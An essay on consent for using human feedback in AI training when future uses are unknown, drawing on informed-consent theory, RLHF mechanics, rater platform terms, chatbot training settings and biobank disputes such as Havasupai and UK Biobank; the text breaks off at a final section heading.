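# Consent to AI training when future uses of the data are unknown

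## What consent requires and what human feedback is

Companies that build AI chatbots and similar models train them partly on human feedback, which is how people judge, correct or react to what a model has written. The contributors of this feedback include raters, who are paid to compare answers, and ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. The record of a contributor's judgement can remain in use after the model that prompted it is retired. A company may use that record years later on a system that nobody could have described when the contributor agreed to help.

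Medical researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Biobanks store human samples and linked data for research, much of it not yet planned, so their staff cannot tell donors which studies will follow. Ethicists and biobank managers proposed several forms of consent for this situation, and each might also be used for human feedback. How well they would work there depends on what consent is supposed to do and on what happens to a judgement after a company stores it.

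### The elements of informed consent

Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who has been told what they are agreeing to and understands it. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists the five elements that bioethicists commonly use: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Disclosure is what the investigator tells the person, and comprehension is what the person understands of it. Voluntariness means that no one else controls the decision, for example through threats. Competence is the capacity to make the decision.

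Although consent seems obvious, it needs a place on the list because it is easily overlooked in practice. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of US physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when asked what informed consent meant. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things. Beauchamp and Faden's fuller list therefore divides consent into a decision and an authorisation, and a patient who merely goes along with a proposal has not authorised it.

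They also separate two senses of the term. In one, a person with substantial understanding, and largely free of control by others, intentionally authorises somebody to do something. In the other, consent is whatever approval satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. A thoughtful minor may authorise a treatment without being able to give legally valid consent, and an adult may sign a valid form without knowing what it says. The second case is more worrying for AI training, since accepting a company's terms takes about a second.

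The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out three legal standards for how much a person must be told. The professional standard requires disclosing whatever practitioners customarily mention, the reasonable person standard whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, and the individual standard whatever this particular patient would find relevant given their own values. If AI laboratories customarily say nothing about military customers, the professional standard would let a laboratory leave that information out, but the individual standard would require it to tell any rater who is a pacifist.

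### Why the purpose has to be stated

People consent to an act under some description of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man who agrees to a physician's touch as part of a cancer examination has not thereby agreed to the same touch for some other reason. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explains that consent is a propositional attitude, like believing or hoping: its object is a proposition that describes what will happen. Someone who consents to A need not have consented to B, even if A entails or causes B, because they may not have noticed the connection. Some parents at Alder Hey Hospital in England had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and then learned that the hospital had removed organs. Although organs consist of tissue, O'Neill holds that the parents were right, as a point of logic, to say that they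 had never agreed to the removal of organs.

By the same reasoning, a rater who agrees to help build a chat assistant has not agreed to help build a coding agent, even if the company sees the agent as an obvious extension of the assistant.

The other elements of consent also depend on the purpose. People cannot understand a use that no one has described, and a right to refuse is worth little to someone who does not know there is something to refuse. Competence depends on the purpose too, because the capacity a person needs varies with the kind of decision. The purpose also matters for a reason unrelated to avoiding harm. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, point out that consent lets people compare the purposes of research with their own values and adopt those purposes as their own. This is probably the most important consideration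 for raters, because a leaked preference between two chatbot replies will seldom hurt the person who expressed it, but that person may care very much what the preference helped to build.

The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, includes the purposes of the research in the first item that investigators must disclose (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). Investigators must also describe reasonably foreseeable risks to the subject and, where appropriate, warn that there may be risks nobody can yet foresee. The regulation therefore allows people to consent when some risks are unknown, provided investigators disclose that uncertainty.

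Lay people seem to care about specificity too. In an experiment in *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, participants rated the validity of a donor's consent on a seven-point scale. The average score was 6.49 when the donor had received specific information about the research, 5.79 when the information was broad and 4.87 when there was none. Participants in the broad condition still agreed that the consent was valid. Frozen eggs are a more intimate contribution than chatbot ratings, so the gaps might well be smaller for judgments of raters' consent.

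More detail does not always make consent better. O'Neill argues that consent can never be perfectly specific, because anyone can expand a description endlessly. On this view, consent should assure people that they are not being deceived or coerced, and for that a person needs a modest amount of accurate information, a way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. Beauchamp and Faden instead base consent on autonomous choice, so they require substantial understanding.

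This disagreement matters a good deal when the future use is unknown. If the point of consent is to rule out deception, a company that openly says it does not know what it will build has met its obligation, at least while contributors can still withdraw. But if consent has to be an act of self-government, the same admission may not give contributors anything specific enough to authorise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethicists generally accept consent when side effects are unknown only because the science is young. That supports the company only to the extent that it really is ignorant of future uses, which a company already in talks with a defence ministry could not claim.

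### How a comparison trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of turning human judgements into model behaviour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) describes four steps. Raters rank a model's possible outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the designers combine their verdicts. The designers then use the rankings to create a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

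The mathematics of the reward model is short. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as the standard choice. Suppose a rater sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and prefers A. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r(A) and r(B), and the probability that a rater prefers A is taken to be

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

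The predicted probability that the rater chooses A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by one point, and about 0.95 when A leads by three. Developers fit the model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, this penalty is about 0.31 when the model had A ahead by one point and about 1.31 when it had B ahead by one point. Training therefore moves the scores towards the rater's choices, and adjusts them most where the model was most wrong.

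The resulting reward model applies to far more answers than the ones people judged. In the last step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model towards whatever scored well. A rater who preferred the plainer of two explanations of a tax form may therefore have slightly raised the score of plain explanations on subjects that never came up in the task. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the main model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but this changes little for the contributor.

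A stored comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Nothing in the text ties it to a particular product. A developer can use the comparisons to fine-tune a model to imitate the preferred answers, to fit a new reward model for a successor, or to test models. An application that asks users to choose between two replies shows them the same two boxes whatever the developer does with the choices. Lambert observes that the developer may train future models on the choices or only use them to compare existing models.

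Researchers also convert old comparisons into forms that the original project did not involve. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turned existing preference pairs into multiple-choice questions so that a program could check the model's answers during training. It involved no new human data collection and treated consent as a matter for the original dataset agreements. Researchers can tell contributors exactly what their work is for when the use is narrow and immediate. The annotators for *PRISM* (2026) were told that their labels would calibrate an evaluation rubric and an automated judge for that one research project, but they were members of a related research lab doing the work as part of their regular duties.

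Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so an old dataset becomes less useful as models change. A comparison's meaning is also less certain than the formula suggests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often produce a response on the spot without holding any settled opinion. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. It would therefore be rash to treat a comparison as the rater's endorsement of the behaviour it helps to produce, let alone as permission for a new use.

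### An invented laboratory

An invented example makes the problem easier to handle. A laboratory pays 1,000 raters to make 200 comparisons each, and tells them that the data is for "a helpful chat assistant". It now holds 200,000 comparisons, of which each rater supplied a tenth of one percent. Four later uses follow:

- The laboratory trains a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, using a reward model fitted to the comparisons.
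- Its researchers build a model for studying persuasion, since the comparisons show what kind of wording people like.
- It licenses a model trained on the comparisons to a defence ministry.
- Another company buys the laboratory, and the dataset goes with it.

Some raters would be happy with all four uses, while others would object to only one. The defence licence is the awkward case, because the ministry might be using the same chat assistant that the raters helped to build. The description they agreed to would then still be accurate, even though they hadn't expected that customer.

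### Project, operator and capability

When a person agrees to contribute data, three separate things may be unknown: the project (what the data will go into), the operator (the person or organisation that will run the project or the resulting system), and the capability (what that system will be able to do).

For biobanks, the main unknowns are which projects will use the samples and data, and who will run those projects. *Biobanking in health care* (Coppola, Cianflone and colleagues, 2019) describes collections that are kept for the long term and linked to current or future research, and gives the example of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug whose development started from stored tumour specimens. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) recounts a controversy in 2024 and 2025 over the use of UK Biobank data in insurance-adjacent and embryo-screening research, which differed from the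 therapeutic aims that donors had heard about.

The Common Rule addresses both of these unknowns. Investigators who use its broad consent option must describe the types of research that may follow and the types of institutions or researchers that might conduct it. The rule has no similar requirement for capability. The risks that investigators must disclose are risks to the subject, but most of what a powerful AI system might do would affect other people.

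Biobanks also involve some unknown capability. Physicians at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks in 1951, without her consent, and the resulting cell line contributed to polio vaccines and is still in laboratories around the world. But a stored sample ordinarily yields findings that other people have to develop into a drug or a test before they affect anyone, whereas human feedback directly shapes the behaviour of a working system. When that system is a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, its developers learn much of what it can do by testing it after training, so they could not have told the raters about those capabilities beforehand.

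Most of a model's raw ability comes from other stages of training, and feedback mainly shapes how the model uses that ability. A rater in the invented laboratory helped make the coding agent one that people find worth using, though the agent learned to program in those other stages. Someone who objects to the agent may reasonably object to that help as well.

The invented uses differ in which of the three unknowns they mainly involve. For the persuasion model, it is the project. For the licence and the sale, it is the operator, although a buyer can start its own projects, which makes the project and the capability uncertain again. The coding agent combines a new project with a capability that the raters had no way to judge. These differences matter because a laboratory can promise much more about projects and operators than about capability. It can rule out persuasion research, refuse military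 customers, or write conditions into a sale, but it can promise only to test for a capability, to tell contributors what it finds, or to stop using their data beyond some agreed point.

### Five forms of consent

The main forms of consent differ in how much they leave open about future use. Specific consent covers one described study or use, which here would be the chat assistant only. Blanket consent covers any future use, without limits or oversight, and would permit all four later uses. Broad consent lies between them and is a single agreement to a described range of future uses, subject to stated rules and oversight. Tiered consent lets the person accept or refuse separate categories of use, so a rater might allow the coding agent and refuse the defence licence. Dynamic consent informs people of new uses over time and lets them change their choices. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014),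 in *Dynamic consent*, built it around a personalised digital interface between researchers and participants.

Writers use these names inconsistently, especially "blanket" and "broad." The survey in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* asked people about "blanket consent" under which a committee would review every project, an arrangement many others would call broad. When a company or biobank says its contributors gave broad consent, it helps to check the stated range of uses and which body enforces it.

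## What people who give feedback agree to today

Raters and ordinary users agree to different documents. A rater usually joins a vendor's platform as an independent contractor and agrees to terms about payment, secrecy and ownership. A user accepts a chatbot's terms of service and may find a setting that controls training if they look for one. Almost all of these arrangements let the laboratory reuse the feedback, usually because the client owns the raters' work and users have agreed to a purpose as vague as improving the company's models.

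### From laboratory to rater

Laboratories often buy comparisons from vendors instead of hiring raters themselves. The laboratory describes a project, the vendor posts tasks on its platform, and raters pick them up, typically for a fee per task. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 vendors between them. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The true numbers are probably higher, because Silva had to work from public sources. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used, and Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, did not confirm to SOMO that it works for Amazon.

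Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their cloud customers order human labelling or evaluation along with computing power, so the client may be any business with a cloud account. Even the vendor can be hard to identify. The encyclopedia entry *Surge AI* cites 2023 reporting that the company, which worked with about a million annotators in 2025, appeared to own DataAnnotation. Critics have faulted that platform for being opaque about its owner.

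Raters often don't learn who the client is or what their work is for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes listings that very commonly omit the client and identify the project by a nickname or a few words. One project, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage, and Dias could not establish who wanted them. That project involved collecting data rather than rating answers, but the same platforms recruit for both.

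The client may turn out to be one that workers would have refused. Dias recounts an investigation, published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in February 2026, which found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. Appen, a large vendor, was among the suppliers to Big Safari, a secret military unit. A former Appen worker recalled being kept in the dark about what the work was for. This is worse than the defence licence in the invented laboratory, because the raters there knew the first use of their work, while the Appen workers had not given specific consent even to the project they were working on.

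Raters who learn who the customer is may not be free to tell anyone. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, forbids "disclosing the identity of customers" in its *Community Guidelines*, which suggests that some raters do learn customers' names. It also forbids sharing project information, even with other contributors. Mercor, another platform, lets people post "high-level summaries" of their work online but prohibits them from naming clients. Appen tells workers not to discuss confidential information in chat groups that it does not run.

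Outlier forbids raters from keeping "any records or logs related to Platform Materials" outside the platform's own systems. This matters for consent because it makes it harder for raters to find out whether they contributed to a use they object to. If a laboratory later announced that it was licensing a model to a defence ministry, a rater who objected would have no list of the projects they had worked on, and could not ask a former colleague which projects had been for that laboratory without breaking the rules.

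Clients have a reason for some of this secrecy. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale, and Google quickly said it would cut ties with the vendor. Silva cites reports that Google wanted to keep Meta from seeing its strategy, priorities and data, which suggests how much a vendor's project list can reveal. (Scale told SOMO that it "remains an independent company".) Protecting such information is a good reason to withhold a client's name but a much weaker reason to withhold the kind of use, since a vendor could tell raters that a project is, or might be, for an armed force without revealing the client's planned product.

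### Ownership and reuse

Platform contracts deal with later use mainly by transferring ownership. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an older marketplace where clients, called requesters, post small paid tasks. Under its *Participation Agreement*, whatever a worker produces is a "work made for hire", a US copyright term for work that legally belongs to whoever commissioned it. All ownership rights "will vest with that Requester immediately upon your performance of those Tasks". Workers also waive their moral rights, which are an author's rights to be named and to object to distortions of the work. The clause does not limit how the requester can later use the work.

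According to *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, an article by DeleteMe, a company that sells data-removal services, Outlier's terms require raters to assign their evaluations, code and ideas to Outlier automatically. Where the law does not allow an assignment, raters instead grant Outlier a perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide licence. Mercor requires workers to sign a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement, which it says "protects the client's IP and data".

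Clauses that assign rights in the feedback to the client may have little effect when the feedback is only a comparison, because a click that records a preference for answer A over answer B may be too slight for copyright to cover. If so, the assignment matters mostly for prompts and rewritten answers, and the client can reuse the preferences because it has them and hasn't promised anyone that it won't.

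Scale's privacy terms come closer to describing later uses. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier, includes the feedback that raters submit on AI models in their "activity." Scale may use this information to improve its own products and its customers' products, which covers almost any model a customer might train. It may also share raters' content with customers. If another company acquires all or part of Scale's business or stock, Scale may disclose personal information as part of the deal, and it promises "reasonable efforts" to notify people when their information goes to an unaffiliated company. That wording would cover a purchase like Meta's, though this does not mean that Meta received any rater's information. These terms date from September 2025, and Outlier posted a newer version in March 2026.

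Scale also has to give a legal basis for each use of Europeans' data. For improving products, it cites its "legitimate interest in developing new and innovative features, products, or services" rather than consent. EU law sometimes lets a company use personal data on this basis without asking permission. So although raters have accepted terms that allow their data to be used to improve customers' products, Scale does not treat them as having consented to that use.

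The Mechanical Turk and Outlier arrangements are therefore best classified as contracts with no consent to later uses, and Mercor's looks much the same. They differ from blanket consent because a person who gives blanket consent has at least considered future uses and decided to permit them all. A rater on these platforms has only decided to sell some work, even though the client ends up with about as much freedom to use the data as blanket consent would give.

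Paid workers ordinarily have no say over how their work is used, and defenders of the platforms could argue that raters are no different. A carpenter who sells a table doesn't decide who eats at it, and few people think the carpenter's consent is missing. The comparison seems fair for ownership but less convincing for secrecy, because a carpenter or a programmer can usually find out who is hiring and turn the job down, while a rater on an unnamed project cannot. The sociologist Milagros Miceli, who leads a research group on algorithms and ethics in Berlin, told Dias that all workers should know who they are working for. Meeting this modest demand would let a rater refuse the first client, but it wouldn't address that client's later projects.

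Some platforms also collect training data from people who have not yet rated anything. In a 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy*, Mercor reserved the right to put a selection of applicants' interviews into a dataset "to train models for talent evaluation". An applicant might therefore help to build a product that judges other applicants. Mercor named this use in advance, which most platforms don't do for ratings, and it let workers ask for deletion. But it treated using the platform as acknowledgement of the terms, so applicants could refuse only by not applying. Specific consent is rare in this trade, and although the *PRISM* annotators came close to giving it, they worked inside a research lab.

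### The complaints against Outlier

Platforms also collect data about the raters, and Scale does say that raters consent to this. In noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the Vienna-based privacy group announced five complaints it had filed that day, 27 October, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers.

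The complaints make three allegations, as summarised by Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*:

- Scale let advertising and analytics tools track raters on the platform.
- It put them through repeated biometric identity checks, run by a company called Persona.
- It did not answer requests from raters for their own data.

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Reuters found references to as many as 19 trackers in the filings, while *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) gives 16, citing a report by the research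 group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works, which both worked with noyb on the complaints.

Scale told Reuters on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", that it discloses its practices and that those practices require contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. No regulator had ruled on the allegations by early November.

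Scale's reply is harder to reconcile with its own notice on screen monitoring, a separate tool that some projects require. Popular AI (2026) examined the notice, dated 19 August 2026, in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The tool captures a rater's screen about once a minute, and the captures can include other tabs, notifications and personal content. Raters switch the tool on themselves, as Scale has pointed out, but in the notice Scale expressly disclaims GDPR consent as its legal basis and relies on legitimate interests instead. Raters may refuse monitoring, but they then cannot start or continue a paid session on a project that requires it. They can still work on unmonitored projects.

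Raters agree to the monitoring in the everyday sense, by clicking to allow it, while Scale has chosen a legal basis that does not depend on their agreement. That may well be lawful, but it makes "contributors consent" a weaker claim than it sounds, at least for this tool.

How weak this consent is depends partly on what a rater loses by refusing. The DiPLab report draws on 35 interviews with European workers, most of whom had university degrees and lived in expensive countries. Carrer reports that they earned about €1,200 a month on average, some 30 percent below the cost of living. Outlier did not pay them for time spent waiting for tasks, and it paid half for a task that ran over its limit, usually around 20 minutes. One former rater, whom Carrer calls Clara, had started while studying and needed the money for rent. Thirty-five interviews can't represent 900,000 people, and needing money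 does not by itself make a decision involuntary in Beauchamp and Faden's sense, which concerns control by others. But a rater who loses the task by stopping to read a notice is unlikely to read it, and so understands less of what they are agreeing to, even if no one has pressured them.

The complaints are about what Scale learns about its raters, so even if noyb won completely, that would not settle which models a customer may train on their ratings. Scale has said that it does not use contributors' personal data to train customers' models. It presumably means data like identity documents and activity logs rather than the ratings, because customers buy the ratings to train on them.

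The allegation most relevant to reuse is noyb's claim, reported by Popular AI, that four contributors asked for their data and got no answer. Outlier forbids raters from keeping their own records, so such a request may be their only way to learn which of their judgements the company still holds.

### What users agree to

Chatbot users generally keep whatever rights they have in what they type, and the large companies let them turn off training on it. Companies revise these settings often. In late 2025, business accounts usually had stricter terms than personal ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described their settings for personal accounts at that time as follows.

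| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On unless the user turns it off | The user chooses, with the switch already set to on | On by default for adults, as part of the setting that saves activity |
| Rating an answer | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has turned training off | Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Google may use the rating and the attached chat even if the user has turned activity off |
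| Human review | Staff and outside contractors may read chats for safety, support and legal reasons, and to improve models unless the user has opted out | Staff may read chats that users send as feedback or that need a safety check | Reviewers, some from outside companies, read a sample of chats |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | 18 months by default, 72 hours with activity off, and up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen |

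The second row matters most for human feedback. A person who has turned off training in ChatGPT and later clicks a thumbs-down because an answer about their medication was wrong may hand over the whole conversation for training. OpenAI disclosed this on its help pages. But O'Neill's point about consent still applies with some force, because telling a company that an answer was bad is a different act from letting it train on everything that came before the answer. Many users will not have noticed that clicking the thumbs-down does both.

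None of the three companies tied the setting to a particular model or product, so a user could not allow training for a chat assistant and refuse it for a coding agent. No outside body decided which later uses counted as "improving" the models. Leaving the setting on knowingly is best classified as blanket consent to training by that company, not broad consent, because the range of uses is nearly unlimited and there is no oversight. If someone has never seen the setting, it is hard to find any consent beyond their original acceptance of the terms.

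In 2025 Anthropic took the unusual step of asking existing users, who had signed up under a different rule, to decide whether it could train on their chats. Until then it had not trained on consumers' chats by default, except those they sent as feedback. In August 2025 it announced that it would do so if users allowed it, and gave existing users until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to choose. After the deadline, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The new rule applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user reopened.

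That was more than contract law alone would have prompted many companies to do. But the new request to existing users was still for blanket consent, and the way Anthropic asked was less impressive. TechCrunch described a window with a prominent "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" out of habit without turning the switch off therefore agreed to training and to five years of storage, and it is doubtful that this authorised either. If Anthropic had left the switch unset and required a choice before the window closed, it would have collected less data, but the remaining agreements would have been much easier to believe.

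When someone reviews a user's conversation, the reviewer becomes a second contributor to it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The two can represent other users only if a court agrees.

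OpenAI's help pages said in 2025 that outside service providers might see chats, so part of the dispute may be over whether that disclosure is enough. Scale also relies on having disclosed its practices in the dispute over Outlier. If the allegations are right, a contractor working under a vendor's secrecy rules may read a conversation written by a user who does not know that the contractor exists. The user has accepted OpenAI's terms and the contractor has accepted the vendor's, but neither can find out what the other agreed to, even though the resulting comparison contains the user's words and the contractor's judgement.

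### From a chat assistant to a targeting system

The invented laboratory's defence licence has a real counterpart with far graver stakes. Maven is a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

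Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Amodei also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

Many people gave feedback that was used to train Claude. Nobody has shown that any particular person's judgements affected how Claude behaved inside Maven, and it may be impossible to show, because each comparison makes only small changes spread across the model. Amodei's remark about the human decision concerns who is responsible for a strike. It doesn't address the objection of a contributor who would have refused to improve a model for military use, however the military divides the work between people and software.

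His other remark is more troubling for consent, because if the head of the company that trained a model does not know what it did in a given operation, the company could not have told contributors in any notice. But Anthropic did know who its customers were. In November 2024 it announced with Palantir and Amazon that US intelligence and defence agencies would get access to Claude. Users who accepted the new terms in September 2025 could have found that out beforehand, but people who rated Claude's answers in 2023 could not have. The switch Anthropic offered in 2025 had no setting for people who were glad to improve a chat assistant but did not want to contribute to defence work.

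## Disputes over uses that people had not expected

Contributors who object to a later use of their feedback have few precedents in AI, because training AI on feedback is a recent practice. Medical research has had similar disputes over samples for decades. In most of them, the institution that held the samples could cite some kind of permission, and people argued over whether it covered the new use.

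### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona and have one of the highest rates of diabetes in the world. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked there since 1963, to look into it. Martin recruited a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the tribe would probably not be interested. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that Martin then repeatedly assured the Tribal Council that the research was only about diabetes.

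Researchers began taking blood in 1990 and eventually sampled more than 200 people. Kevin Zuerlein, who collected the first samples, recalled telling each donor that the project was about diabetes, although he also recalled naming schizophrenia and depression as diseases with complicated causes. More than 100 people signed his form, which gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Daniel Benyshek took over in 1991 and noticed that people were reluctant to sign anything, so he described a diabetes project and asked only for oral consent. Benyshek says he collected no forms, but Markow maintains that he did and that they went missing when she moved to another university.

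The diabetes research soon ended. In November 1991, Markow reported that the donors' genes varied too little to explain the disease. Researchers kept using the blood, and Drabiak-Syed cites a count of 23 papers, articles and dissertations, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. Markow also let researchers at other universities have samples with identifying details attached, although the form included a promise that the research would take place at Arizona State. The migration studies concerned theories that people reached North America from Asia. The Arizona Court of Appeals pointed out in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) that these theories contradict the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon.

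The tribe found out almost by accident in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, attended a doctoral candidate's dissertation defence and asked whether he had the donors' permission. He had assumed that Markow had obtained it. Two months later the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation. It later demanded $50 million, and Tilousi and 51 other members brought their own lawsuit.

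Markow argued that the form allowed research on any disease or behavioural problem. That could reasonably include schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it could include a migration from Asia. A federal court nonetheless dismissed the individual donors' claim over informed consent. It reasoned that they had known "the nature of the contact" when they gave blood, so their consent stood even if researchers had misled them about the purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of the physician's touch, by contrast, the purpose is part of what the patient agrees to.

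No court decided whether the form covered the later studies. The Court of Appeals revived the lawsuits in 2008 on a question about how the plaintiffs had given notice of their claims, and the university settled in April 2010. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, report that the university paid $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. The terms in Turtle Talk's *Havasupai Press Release on the Arizona State DNA Settlement* also included the return of the blood. The president of the university's governing board spoke of wanting to "remedy the wrong that was done".

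The people who signed may well have given consent in Beauchamp and Faden's institutional sense. But they may not have understood that they were authorising research on anything other than diabetes, since almost everything they had been told was about that disease. A broad sentence on a consent form does little to correct the impression left by such a conversation, and the donors who gave only oral consent had not seen that sentence.

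### Newborn blood spots in Texas

Hospitals in Texas put a few drops of blood from newborns' heels on a card, which the state tests for treatable diseases. Parents knew about the test, at least in outline, but state law required it and nobody asked for their consent. In 2002 the state health department began keeping the used cards indefinitely, and it later supplied some of them to researchers without telling the parents. The testing law did not require the department to ask for the parents' permission.

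In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, a 2014 interview, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely puts the collection at about 5 million spots. He recalls that the FBI used some of them to estimate how common certain genetic markers are in the population, and that parents sued after learning of this. But the lawsuit seems to have come before the disclosure. Five parents sued in March 2009 over the storage and research, and the department settled that December. In February 2010, the *Texas Tribune* revealed that the state had given about 800 spots, without names, to an armed forces laboratory that was building a forensic DNA database.

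Under the settlement, Texas destroyed the spots it had stored without consent. The legislature gave parents a right to opt out in 2009 and required their consent for research in 2011.

The parents objected to the storage before they knew about the forensic work, so a harmless research programme would not have satisfied them. Accepting a medical test for their own child did not authorise the state to build a research collection. The remedy was also wasteful, because many parents would probably have agreed to research on childhood disease if asked. The state had never recorded anyone's wishes, so it could not separate the spots of willing families from the rest, and researchers lost them all.

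### LifeGene

LifeGene, run by the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, aimed to follow as many as half a million Swedes to study how genes, environment and habits affect health. Unlike the parents in Texas, the participants had chosen to take part. They were told that their samples and answers would support future research on these questions, and they gave broad consent.

The Swedish Data Inspection Board objected. Swedish law at the time required anyone collecting personal data to have a specific purpose, and the board found "future research" too vague to be one. It ordered LifeGene to stop collecting data. In a 2017 paper on dynamic consent, Budin-Ljøsne, Kaye and colleagues date the suspension to 2013 and attribute it to the requirements of forthcoming regulation, but the board issued its decision in December 2011, under the law then in force. The later date may come from the Swedish parliament's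 response, a temporary law that took effect in December 2013 and gave projects like LifeGene their own legal basis.

The case is a problem for the view that participants' willingness is enough, because the regulator could find a purpose unlawful even when volunteers sincerely wanted to support research that nobody had yet planned. The Swedish rule was stricter here than O'Neill's account, under which honestly telling volunteers that the studies were still undecided would probably have been enough. Parliament's solution was not very informative, because it changed the law instead of making LifeGene describe its purposes more precisely.

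### UK Biobank

UK Biobank holds samples and health data from about 500,000 volunteers, most of whom joined between 2007 and 2010. They gave broad consent to health-related research in the public interest, and the information they received mentioned that commercial companies might use the data. Until early 2006, the project's website promised that insurance companies would not get access even to anonymised data.

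In November 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with several firms that serve the insurance industry, including one that makes health risk scores. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* dates the controversy to 2024 and 2025, but this part began earlier. Privacy campaigners and some geneticists objected. UK Biobank answered that the firms had received only de-identified data for health research, and that its earlier promise about insurers no longer applied because volunteers had received revised information when they enrolled. That information permitted commercial research but did not mention insurers or withdraw the promise.

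A second dispute followed in October 2024, when the *Guardian* reported that a US company, Heliospect Genomics, had used UK Biobank data in developing tests that rank embryos by traits such as predicted IQ. British fertility clinics are not allowed to select embryos this way. Heliospect's application had described research on predicting complex traits but not mentioned embryos. UK Biobank said the company's use of the data appeared entirely consistent with its access conditions.

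In both disputes, UK Biobank has a fairly strong case that the consent covered the research. Predicting disease is health-related, and a method for predicting complex traits has medical uses. A volunteer could accept this and still be dismayed, because they may also care who pays for the research and what the company sells afterwards. UK Biobank's access committee, which decides who may use the data, can check an application against the agreed range of uses, but it cannot assess a product that the application leaves out.

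The insurance dispute also shows that people can go on believing a public promise long after it has been officially withdrawn. Someone who heard in 2005 that insurers would never get the data had no reason to look for a change in the wording two years later. UK Biobank could have avoided much of the trouble with one sentence telling volunteers that the old promise no longer applied. Some of them might then have decided not to take part, and the purpose of telling them would have been to let them make that choice.

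### Two bankruptcies

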